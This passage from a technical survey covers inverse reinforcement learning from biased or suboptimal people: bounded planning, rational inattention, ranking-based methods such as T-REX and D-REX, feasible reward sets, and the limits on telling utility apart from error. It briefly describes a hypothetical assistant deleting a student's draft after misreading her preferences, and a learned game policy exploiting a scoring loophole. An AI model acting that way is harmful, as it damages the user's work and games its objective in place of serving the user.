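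Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and the learner inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game with weaker forces. An assistant then worked out where the player expected each key press to move the craft, and fired whichever thruster would actually move it there. Players landed successfully far more often with the assistant, and their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

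The assistant did this without inferring a reward, because it needed only the player's expected next position. But it also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the game. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence about the players' beliefs than it first appears.

### Limited planning

A user who understands the world perfectly may still choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She takes the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the route is just as long and harder to find. The Boltzmann model can't explain the difference, because its probabilities depend only on each action's value,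 not on how hard that value is to work out.

Jacob and colleagues instead assume that she runs a known search procedure for a limited number of steps b, which they call her budget. The learner infers the reward together with the distribution of budgets:

P(a | s) = sum over b of P(b) × P(a | s, reward, b).

The search procedures improve their answer step by step, so one run to the largest budget also provides the answers for all the smaller ones. The learner therefore doesn't have to repeat the search for every budget b, which would be slow.

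In a simulated maze with five exits, their model predicted 44% of a user's next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly. But the simulated users followed the search procedure that the model assumes, so this was a test under ideal conditions.

The gains almost disappeared on human data. In chess, where the learner knows that players want to win, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a rival model that adjusted how players explore possible moves. In a game where one player describes a colour to another, it was 0.1 points better than the Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped players by skill and 0.8 points worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets made sense, since stronger chess players and players with more time had larger ones. That supports the model as a description of how people think,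 but neither human test shows that it recovers an unknown utility better.

### Errors as the price of attention

In the economic theory of rational inattention, the flight buyer's neglect of layovers is not a mistake. Reading the details of every itinerary takes effort, and she may skip it when she expects the benefit to be too small to justify the effort. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes rational inattention as a two-step process. She first decides what information to collect, knowing that more precise information takes more effort to get, and then picks the option that looks best given what she has learned.

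In the version that Matějka and McKay published in 2015, the cost is λ times the amount of information she takes in, measured by Shannon entropy. Her choice probabilities are then

P(i) = p₀(i)·exp(Vᵢ/λ) / S, where S is the sum of p₀(k)·exp(Vₖ/λ) over all the options.

Here p₀(i) is how often she picks option i across all the situations she might face. If she picks every option equally often, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, her habits bias each choice towards the options she usually picks. Suppose λ is 20 dollars and she takes the faster flight on one booking in ten overall. When a faster flight would leave her 30 dollars better off, she books it 33% of the time, compared with 82% under the ordinary Boltzmann model. A learner that ignored her habits would underestimate what the flight was worth to her.

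To separate utility from the cost of attention, the learner needs to see her in at least two settings where the stakes differ but attention costs the same. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents a test that Caplin and Dean devised in 2015. The learner knows the true situation each time, and has watched for long enough to know how often she makes each choice in it. Her behaviour is rationally inattentive exactly when some utilities and attention costs satisfy two conditions. Given what each choice reveals about her information, no other option would have been better for her on average. And in each setting m, her own way of paying attention must be at least as good as the one she used in any other setting l:

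R(m, m) − z(m) ≥ R(m, l) − z(l),

where R(m, l) is the best expected utility she could get in setting m with the information she collects in setting l, and z is the cost of collecting it.

Suppose a user checks layovers on business trips but not on holiday. The extra cost of checking must be no more than the benefit to her on a business trip and no less than the benefit she would get on holiday. The learner gets a range of utilities and costs that explain her choices equally well. A utility of zero, with the same cost everywhere, also satisfies these conditions, so the learner has to exclude it separately. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applied this approach to people's comments on videos.

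Separating a buyer's utility from the effort of comparing options is useful because an assistant doesn't face the same effort as the buyer. If it can compare layovers almost effortlessly, it should book the 60-dollar flight, even though she was right not to spend an evening looking for it. The assistant may not always need to know her utility. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) shows in a related model that a designer can make users better off just by giving more exposure to the options they already tend to choose.

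### Why a biased user can reveal more

Each model so far covers one or two kinds of error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many of them in one framework. An optimal planner computes the value of each state by applying the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)],

again and again until the values settle. Chan and colleagues noticed that they could represent many known biases by changing one part of this equation.

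| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum, and actions follow the Boltzmann formula |
| Illusion of control | Each transition probability is raised to the power n and rescaled, so that likely outcomes seem more certain when n is above 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescaled |
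| Loss aversion | Gains become log(1 + r) and losses become −c × log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Focus on the most intense moment | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) replaces the sum |
| Heavy discounting | γ is lower |
| Short horizon | The planner stops after h updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′)) replaces the sum |

Chan and colleagues simulated users with each bias, at many strengths, and gave the learner the correct model of the user. The first tests used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner observed up to 30 steps and updated its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. They scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward.

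They found that every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational user, though they had expected rational users to be the easiest to learn from. Moderate optimism helped most. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

A second environment, a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, shows why a short-sighted user can reveal more about her rewards than a rational one. In one case, the large reward is worth 4 and lies beyond a hole, while a nearer reward is worth either 1 or 0. A rational user walks round to the large reward either way, so the learner finds out nothing about the nearer one. A user who plans only 5 steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. Her short-sightedness loses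 her reward, but it lets the learner infer the nearer reward's value from her behaviour.

The third test simulated drivers merging between two cars, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Those who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when they put a high weight on speed.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (1.386 is a blind guess) | Similarity of inferred to true reward (1 is a perfect match) |
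|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The similarity scores come from a second inference method, which returns a single best estimate instead of a posterior.

Chan and colleagues also proved that rational behaviour can reveal nothing about the reward in cases where Boltzmann behaviour reveals all of it. Suppose a faster flight is worth either $10 or $40 more to the flight buyer than its extra fare. If she chooses perfectly, she books it in both cases. If she is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.05, she books it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a learner that sees enough of her choices can tell the two cases apart.

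The proof assumes that the learner knows the user's exact choice probabilities and the correct β. Both are hard to get, and without β the learner faces the problem of scale again. The errors also leave the user worse off, so it would be odd to advise her to make more of them. Chan and colleagues do suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they did not test this on people.

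### When the learner assumes noise instead

The benefit depends on the learner having the right model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with the same biased users, but with a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The result was often worse than keeping the prior. In the random environments, the harm from using the wrong model was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases.

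In the ice grid, for example, a user who plans at most 4 steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because she never considers the distant one. The Boltzmann learner assumes she compared the two, so it infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller.

A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. When the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it still did much better than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, heavy discounting and a short horizon.

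These comparisons probably make the Boltzmann model look weaker than it is, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10. Estimating β, as Ghosal and colleagues did, offsets much of the harm when users are short-sighted but not when they are optimistic, so optimism is the stronger reason to model the bias itself.

### Learning the bias from data

Each bias model is a new guess about the user, and a wrong guess can do as much harm as ignoring her biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late because she underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she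 would have more writing to do.

One reply is that Boltzmann noise is also a guess, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest that it is often a worse one than a roughly correct model of the bias. But their rough models still had the right kind of bias, whereas the learner is wrong about which kind the student has. Weighing several explanations at once, as Evans and colleagues do, is a better defence if the true explanation is among them. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid having to list possible explanations by learning the bias from data.

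Shah and colleagues treat the user's planning as an unknown function that turns an environment and a reward into behaviour. Behaviour alone can't identify the reward, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward is compatible with any behaviour under some planning function. Shah and colleagues therefore first assume that the user plans in the same way in similar environments. This still doesn't distinguish a user who maximises the true reward from one who minimises its negative, because both behave identically. So they also assume either that the learner is given the user's reward on some tasks or that the user is close to optimal.

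The learner represents the user's planning with a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. Given her rewards on some tasks, it trains the network on those tasks, freezes it, and looks for the rewards that explain her behaviour on the rest. Given no rewards, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal users, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour. Without this initial training, the second method obtained only about 3% of the available reward.

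They tested both methods on 12 simulated users in 14 × 14 grids. Six users chose without noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were the same users with Boltzmann noise. The scores below are the average reward that an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

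| Learner's model of the user | Users without noise | Users with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal users | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann users | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Exact planner, nearly optimal user | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias gave the best average results, but mostly because it protected the learner from choosing the wrong standard assumption. For users without noise, it was no better than assuming optimality. For users with noise, it beat the Boltzmann assumption by only one point when the learner knew none of the rewards, and by about 8 points when it knew some. This again shows the value of tasks where the user's aim is known.

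In the last row, an exact planner that ignored bias did about 9 points better than either learned planner on users without noise, even though five of the six users were biased. The network lost more through imprecise planning than it gained by learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that, until neural planners improved, learners would need a compromise between assuming the biases are known and learning them. The network also needed 8,000 demonstrations, far more than an assistant could collect from one person booking flights.

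### Users who are still learning

Some errors are temporary. A new traveller may try several airlines before she finds the one she likes, and a model of fixed biases would treat her early experiments as a lasting trait. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from a user who improves, which depends on how she improves.

Suppose first that she is a no-regret user, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can then find her best option by recommending whatever she chose last time. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and she loses at most f(T) over T choices, these recommendations lose at most 1 + f(T). In a sequential problem, the observer keeps a separate record for each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

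The observer can't count on learning anything else about her utility. Suppose she always flies with airline A. She is a no-regret user if A is worth 1 to her and the others nothing, and also if she likes all the airlines equally. Her choices are identical in the two cases, so the observer's estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long it watches. If A's pilots go on strike, the observer can't tell whether she would mind flying with B.

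A Boltzmann user who is still learning reveals more, because she never entirely stops choosing the other airlines. Once her estimates of them have settled, the observer can convert the frequencies of her choices into differences in utility:

V_A − V_B = (1/β) × log(frequency of A / frequency of B).

If she flies with A on 70% of trips, B on 20% and C on 10%, and β is 0.05 per dollar, then A is worth about $25 more to her than B, and B about $14 more than C. The paper proves that if the total error in her own estimates grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error also shrinks to zero.

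The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options she rarely picks. It also requires the observer to know β. If a traveller's β rose as she grew more careful with experience, she would come to resemble the no-regret user, and the observer would see less and less evidence about every airline except her favourite.

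## Combining several imperfect demonstrators

A user who improves with practice leaves a record of worse and better attempts. If a racing driver's tenth lap is better than her first, she probably values whatever changed between them, even if the tenth lap is still poor. The same reasoning applies to several people with different levels of skill. Methods that use it need to be given either a ranking of the attempts or a limit on how far each person falls short of the best. They also assume that everyone wants the same thing.

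Suppose the flight buyer ignores layovers when she books but notices them when she travels. One day she takes the 60-dollar flight by accident, and afterwards she rates the trip above her usual slow one. Her rating implies that her time is worth at least 20 dollars an hour, whereas her earlier refusals, if read as optimal choices, implied that it was worth less.

### Fitting a reward to a ranking

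*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from trajectories, which are recorded attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and the learner adds up these rewards along trajectory i to get a total Rᵢ. It uses these totals as the utilities in the Bradley-Terry model, with β set to 1, and adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible. It then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

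Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level of performance. T-REX only needs a reward that gives better attempts higher totals, so that reward can give an even higher total to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. A strict ranking also excludes the zero reward, which would give every attempt the same total.

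Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and many old recordings are unranked. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces a second method, D-REX, which generates a ranking automatically. D-REX first trains an imitator on unranked demonstrations, then makes it act at random with probability ε, for several values of ε. It relies on the assumption that more noise means worse performance, ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level, and gives the ranking to T-REX. If the imitator takes the best action 60% of the time and there are many actions to choose from, about 40% of its actions are wrong without noise and about 70% at ε = 0.5.

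The main tests of both methods used demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX, which received the true ranking of its demonstrations, beat the best one in 7 of 8 Atari games. D-REX beat its best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks, two of them with simulated robots. The two methods had different demonstrations, so the table compares each method with its own demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
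|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These scores come from the best of three training runs. A learner can also score high without finding the right reward. In Q*bert, the reward that T-REX learned matched the true one poorly, and D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

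People's rankings contain errors, but T-REX tolerated some errors. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated having about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Crowd workers who ranked the Atari demonstrations got between 63% and 88% of pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in 5 of 8 games. When attempts by several novice human players were ranked by true score, it beat the best player in 3 of 5 games. In the robot tasks, ranking attempts by when they occurred during training worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. A learner could therefore get a usable ranking by watching someone practise.

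### When a learner can beat its demonstrator

The D-REX paper includes a condition that guarantees improvement. Suppose the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and the reward is wrong by at most e in any state. The learner's policy then earns more than the demonstrations do on average if

J* − J_D > g + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here J* is the best achievable expected total, J_D is the demonstrations' average total, and g is the largest difference on any one feature between the learner's expected total and an optimal policy's. With e = 0.01, the last term is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and 2 when γ = 0.99.

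The condition requires a demonstrator bad enough to be improved on, and a learned reward accurate enough to make that improvement. The learner can't check this condition, because every term except γ depends on the true reward. Rankings help by reducing e. Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each random, correct comparison halves the set of wrong rewards, so ten comparisons remove 99.9% of them. They acknowledge that a learner can't obtain such random comparisons in practice, and they use noise as a substitute.

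That substitute fails when the demonstrator has a consistent bias. If the flight buyer refuses the 60-dollar flight every time, so does her imitator. Adding noise makes the imitator accept it up to half the time, and D-REX ranks those records lower, so the learner assigns accepting a lower reward than refusing. T-REX could correct the error with a ranking the buyer made after travelling.

Another objection, from Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, is that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. For three ranked trajectories with totals r₁, r₂ and r₃, if r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the ranking is most probable when r₂ is their midpoint. D-REX therefore gives the middle trajectory that total whether its noise level was 1% or 50%.

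They measured how performance really falls with noise in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted almost perfectly:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four letters are fitted numbers. Their method, SSRR, uses an existing IRL algorithm to learn a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, fits the curve to the rough totals, and then trains a new reward to minimize the average of (R(τ) − σ(η))², where R(τ) is the new total for trajectory τ.

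| Simulated robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true one, which would be impossible if the true reward were unknown. They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five poor demonstrations. Counting only successful strokes, the robot's returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, but a quarter of its strokes failed.

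The curve still depends on noise worsening performance in a regular way. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) pointed out that the damage depends on whether the noise occurs at an important moment, and that random noise produces only some kinds of bad performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

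### Occupancy measures and linear programming

A ranking method returns a single reward, but another approach keeps the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits what the learner knows. This approach describes each demonstrator by an occupancy measure d(s, a), the share of time she spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ. These shares add to 1, and her average reward is r·d, the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a) over all states and actions.

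The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative d that satisfy a balance condition in every state s:

sum over a of d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × sum over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′)d(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The condition says that time spent in a state must equal arrivals from the start and from other states. Since the condition is linear in d, finding the best policy is a linear program, which maximizes r·d.

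Every linear program has a dual. Here, the dual looks for a number v(s) for each state that minimizes (1 − γ)μ·v, subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action.

Any v that satisfies these inequalities is an upper limit on what any policy can earn from each state. The duality theorem says that the lowest such limit equals the best policy's reward. A demonstrator's suboptimality gap under r is therefore at most ε exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities and

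(1 − γ)μ·v − r·d ≤ ε.

These conditions are linear in r and v together, so a computer can search the whole feasible set efficiently.

### Adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider a racing team that can watch its test drivers and juniors as well as its professional drivers. They assume that one expert is optimal and that the learner knows a limit ξ on how far each of the others falls short of optimal performance.

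Suppose the optimal expert takes action A, and a second expert, whose choice is known to be at most ξ worse than optimal, takes B. The first choice implies r(A) ≥ r(B), and the second adds r(A) − r(B) ≤ ξ, which limits how much better A can be. In the flight example, the first two choices put w between 25 and 40 dollars an hour. If another traveller with the same value of time declines the 100-dollar flight, and the learner knows that this cost her at most 30 dollars, then 4w − 100 ≤ 30, which lowers the upper limit on w from 40 to 32.5.

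A suboptimal expert adds nothing if she behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if ξ is as large as the worst possible loss. She adds less if she acts randomly, because the upper bound on the loss from a bad action she takes with probability p rises from ξ to as much as ξ/p. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning the smaller set is no easier than learning from the optimal expert alone. It can take many more samples when the suboptimal experts act randomly, because the learner must estimate how often they take rare actions.

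### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

The remaining difficulty is finding an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require one. Each demonstrator k has a declared gap εₖ, an upper limit on how much she loses compared with acting optimally. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

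Two suboptimal choices can then be enough to determine the value of an hour, w, exactly. The flight buyer, whose time is worth 30 dollars an hour, loses 30 dollars by declining the 60-dollar flight that saves 3 hours. A colleague who values time equally pays 140 dollars to save 4 hours, and so loses 20 dollars. If the learner knows both gaps, the first choice gives 3w − 60 ≤ 30, so w is at most 30. The second gives 140 − 4w ≤ 20, so w is at least 30. Together, they imply that w is 30.

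A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when some reward still in it would make her lose more than her declared gap. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is enough by itself:

ε′ < α/|Z|,

where ε′ is her declared gap, Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time she spends outside it. To prove it, they consider a reward spread evenly over Z and zero elsewhere, scaled to add up to 1. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/|Z|. If Z has 100 pairs and she spends 20% of her time elsewhere, a declared gap below 0.002 excludes this reward.

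Two theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. Both measure the error by the gap that the truly optimal behaviour, with occupancy d*, would have under the worst remaining reward. The first theorem says that this error is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for any weighted mixture d of the demonstrators, where ε is the same weighted average of their declared gaps and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the occupancies. The mixture loses at most ε under any remaining reward. Replacing d with d* then changes the total by at most the second quantity, because no reward exceeds 1. This bound is useful only if the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, are close to optimal.

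The second theorem covers demonstrators who are all far from optimal, like the two travellers. Take any wrong reward r̃, meaning one under which d* loses more than some tolerance δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a correct reward r′, one under which d* is optimal, with two properties. Under r′, her gap must be within δ of the declared εₖ without exceeding it. Moving from r′ to r̃ must also increase the advantage of d* over her. Her gap under the wrong reward is then

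gap(r̃, dₖ) = gap(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + gap(r′, dₖ).

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least εₖ − δ, so their sum exceeds εₖ and the learner discards r̃. If every wrong reward has such a demonstrator, the error is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, even though there are infinitely many wrong rewards.

### Where likelihood and ranking methods go wrong

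Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which two older approaches keep a large error while the feasible set is nearly or exactly right. In the case for maximum entropy IRL, A is better than B. One person, with a declared gap of 0.01, picks A 99% of the time, and many others, each with a declared gap of 1, always pick B. The first person's declared gap is enough to exclude from the feasible set any reward that favours B by more than about 0.01. Maximum entropy IRL, with a β for each person set in advance from the declared gap, counts every choice of B as evidence for B. With enough people picking B, its estimate favours B by almost the maximum amount.

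*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead estimates how skilled each demonstrator is. But a Boltzmann learner that estimated each person's β along with the reward would still fail in this example. The people who always pick B are consistent, so the best fit treats them as reliable and the one good demonstrator as someone who chooses at random.

The case against ranking is weaker. In the example used, one demonstrator always takes the best action A, two usually take B and occasionally A, and a fourth takes C. The learner is given only three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. Two of these comparisons mostly favour B, so the ranking method gives all the reward to B. The example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two who prefer B, which T-REX would have if it received the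 full ranking. With those two comparisons added, the same method gives all the reward to A.

### Tests on a grid and a language model

In the first experiment by Kim and colleagues, demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only some of them. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table gives the gap of the truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

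| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the most impressive, because no demonstrator in that group came close to the best route on every trip. But a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, since every behaviour is optimal under it. The table therefore doesn't show how well a robot trained on the inferred reward would cross the grid.

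The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training with the feasible-set method, the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

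Part of this advantage may come from extra information. The feasible-set method also received a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown", and its objective was to score the demonstrators above that baseline. The objective therefore included the information that the demonstrators' only kind of mistake was bad.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

The method needs something like this baseline because a constant reward satisfies every constraint, whatever the demonstrators do. Even a perfect recovery result guarantees only that the best behaviour is optimal under each remaining reward, so terrible behaviour may be optimal too.

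Kim and colleagues pick the reward that maximizes r·(d̄ − d₀), where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy and d₀ is that of a policy known to be much worse. They also suggest penalizing actions that no demonstrator took, which is risky if the best action is among them. A third option is to add known differences in performance between demonstrators as further linear constraints. This restores the information that ranking methods use, and any positive difference rules out the constant reward.

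### Wrong gaps and shared biases

The declared gaps are harder to obtain than a ranking. Someone can often tell that one driver is better than another, but to say that the flight buyer's colleague lost at most 20 dollars, they must already know roughly what her time is worth. The gaps also need to be nearly exact for the second theorem to be useful. If both travellers' gaps are 10 dollars too large, w can be anywhere from 27.5 to 33.3. If both are 10 dollars too small, w must be at most 26.7 and at least 32.5, which is impossible. We can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong, but not which gap to change.

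When the gaps are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and lowering them while monitoring performance. Lowering them too far can exclude the true reward, as an understated δ did for a single user. They did not test this risk in their experiments, because they gave every demonstrator the same declared gap of 0.1.

A contradiction can also arise because people want different things. If the colleague's time is worth 50 dollars an hour, paying 140 dollars was the right choice for her and her gap is zero. Her choice then implies that w is at least 35, which conflicts with the flight buyer's limit of 30. Pooling people's choices makes sense for a shared task such as driving a fast lap, but less sense for learning one person's tastes.

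The hardest case is a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a hundred travellers all ignore layovers and decline the 60-dollar flight. With the correct gap of 30 dollars, each refusal implies only that w is at most 30, so the refusals after the first add no information. If an observer assumes a gap of zero because the travellers all agree, the upper limit on w falls to 20, and no traveller's choice contradicts that limit.

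## Whether choices alone can separate utility from error

Travellers who ignore layovers can make exactly the same choices as travellers who notice everything but value their time less. An observer couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching more travellers, or even by knowing what one of them would choose on every possible booking page. Each choice depends on both what the traveller wants and how she decides, and the observer sees only the choice.

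Suppose a traveller pays for a faster flight whenever it costs less than 18 dollars extra per hour saved. An hour is worth w dollars to her, and she notices a fraction a of the time a flight would save, so she pays when a × w × (hours saved) is more than the extra fare. Her choices show that a × w is 18, but not a or w separately. She could notice 60% of the time saved and value an hour at 30 dollars, or notice all of it and value an hour at 18 dollars. Both explanations predict the same choice for every fare and flight length.

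An assistant that books flights for her needs to know which explanation of her choices is right. If a flight saves 3 hours for 66 dollars more, booking it leaves her 24 dollars better off if she is inattentive and 12 dollars worse off if she is attentive. If these are the only two possibilities, booking is better on average when the probability that she is inattentive is above one third, but her past choices give no evidence about that probability.

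### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They describe a user's policy as π = p(R), where R is her reward and p is a planner, the rule that turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all her biases. They assume the learner already knows her whole policy and how the environment works, so it only has to split π into p and R.

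Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. The traveller's choices, for example, fit each of these descriptions.

| Planner | Reward | Why she pays 15 dollars per hour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | An hour is worth 18 dollars | The flight is worth more than its fare |
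| Notices 60% of the time saved | An hour is worth 30 dollars | The flight still seems worth more than its fare |
| Indifferent, with a fixed rule of paying up to 18 dollars an hour | Nothing matters to her | She follows the rule |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst option | The rational traveller's utility with its sign reversed | The flight is the worse option for her |

Even when a user plans well, her behaviour identifies her reward only up to a state-dependent potential, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Observing her in more varied environments can reduce this ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not help when the planner is unknown.

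Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant from high regret either, where regret is how far the assistant falls short of the best policy for the user's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

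The user's behaviour fits both a reward R and its negative, −R, so the learner can't rule out either. Under R, the assistant's regret is the best possible total minus its own total. Under −R, it is the assistant's own total minus the worst possible total, both measured by R. The two regrets add up to the full range from best to worst, so the assistant's regret is at least half that range under one of the two rewards.

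Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no method is guaranteed to do well if anything might be true. The usual remedy is to assume that simpler explanations are more likely.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this remedy fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

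The shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can be turned into a program for the indifferent user by adding two instructions. The first applies the planner to the reward, which produces the policy π. The second builds a planner that always returns π and pairs it with a reward of zero. A similar addition gives a rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the user does in each state and 0 for anything else. Negating that reward and making the planner minimise it gives the anti-rational version. If each conversion adds at most c bits, each of these three pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour.

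The same reasoning applies to the true planner and reward. If the reward is reversed and the planner is replaced with one that responds to any reward as the original would to its negative, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by a few bits at most. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes the user's true reward from its negative.

The proof depends on the language in which the programs are written. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions cost at most c bits, and they consider c small enough in any sensible language. But someone could design a language that describes the true pair with a single 0 and needs enormous programs for every other pair. In ordinary programming languages, the assumption that c is small looks safe, because a short loop can find the best action and a minus sign can reverse a reward.

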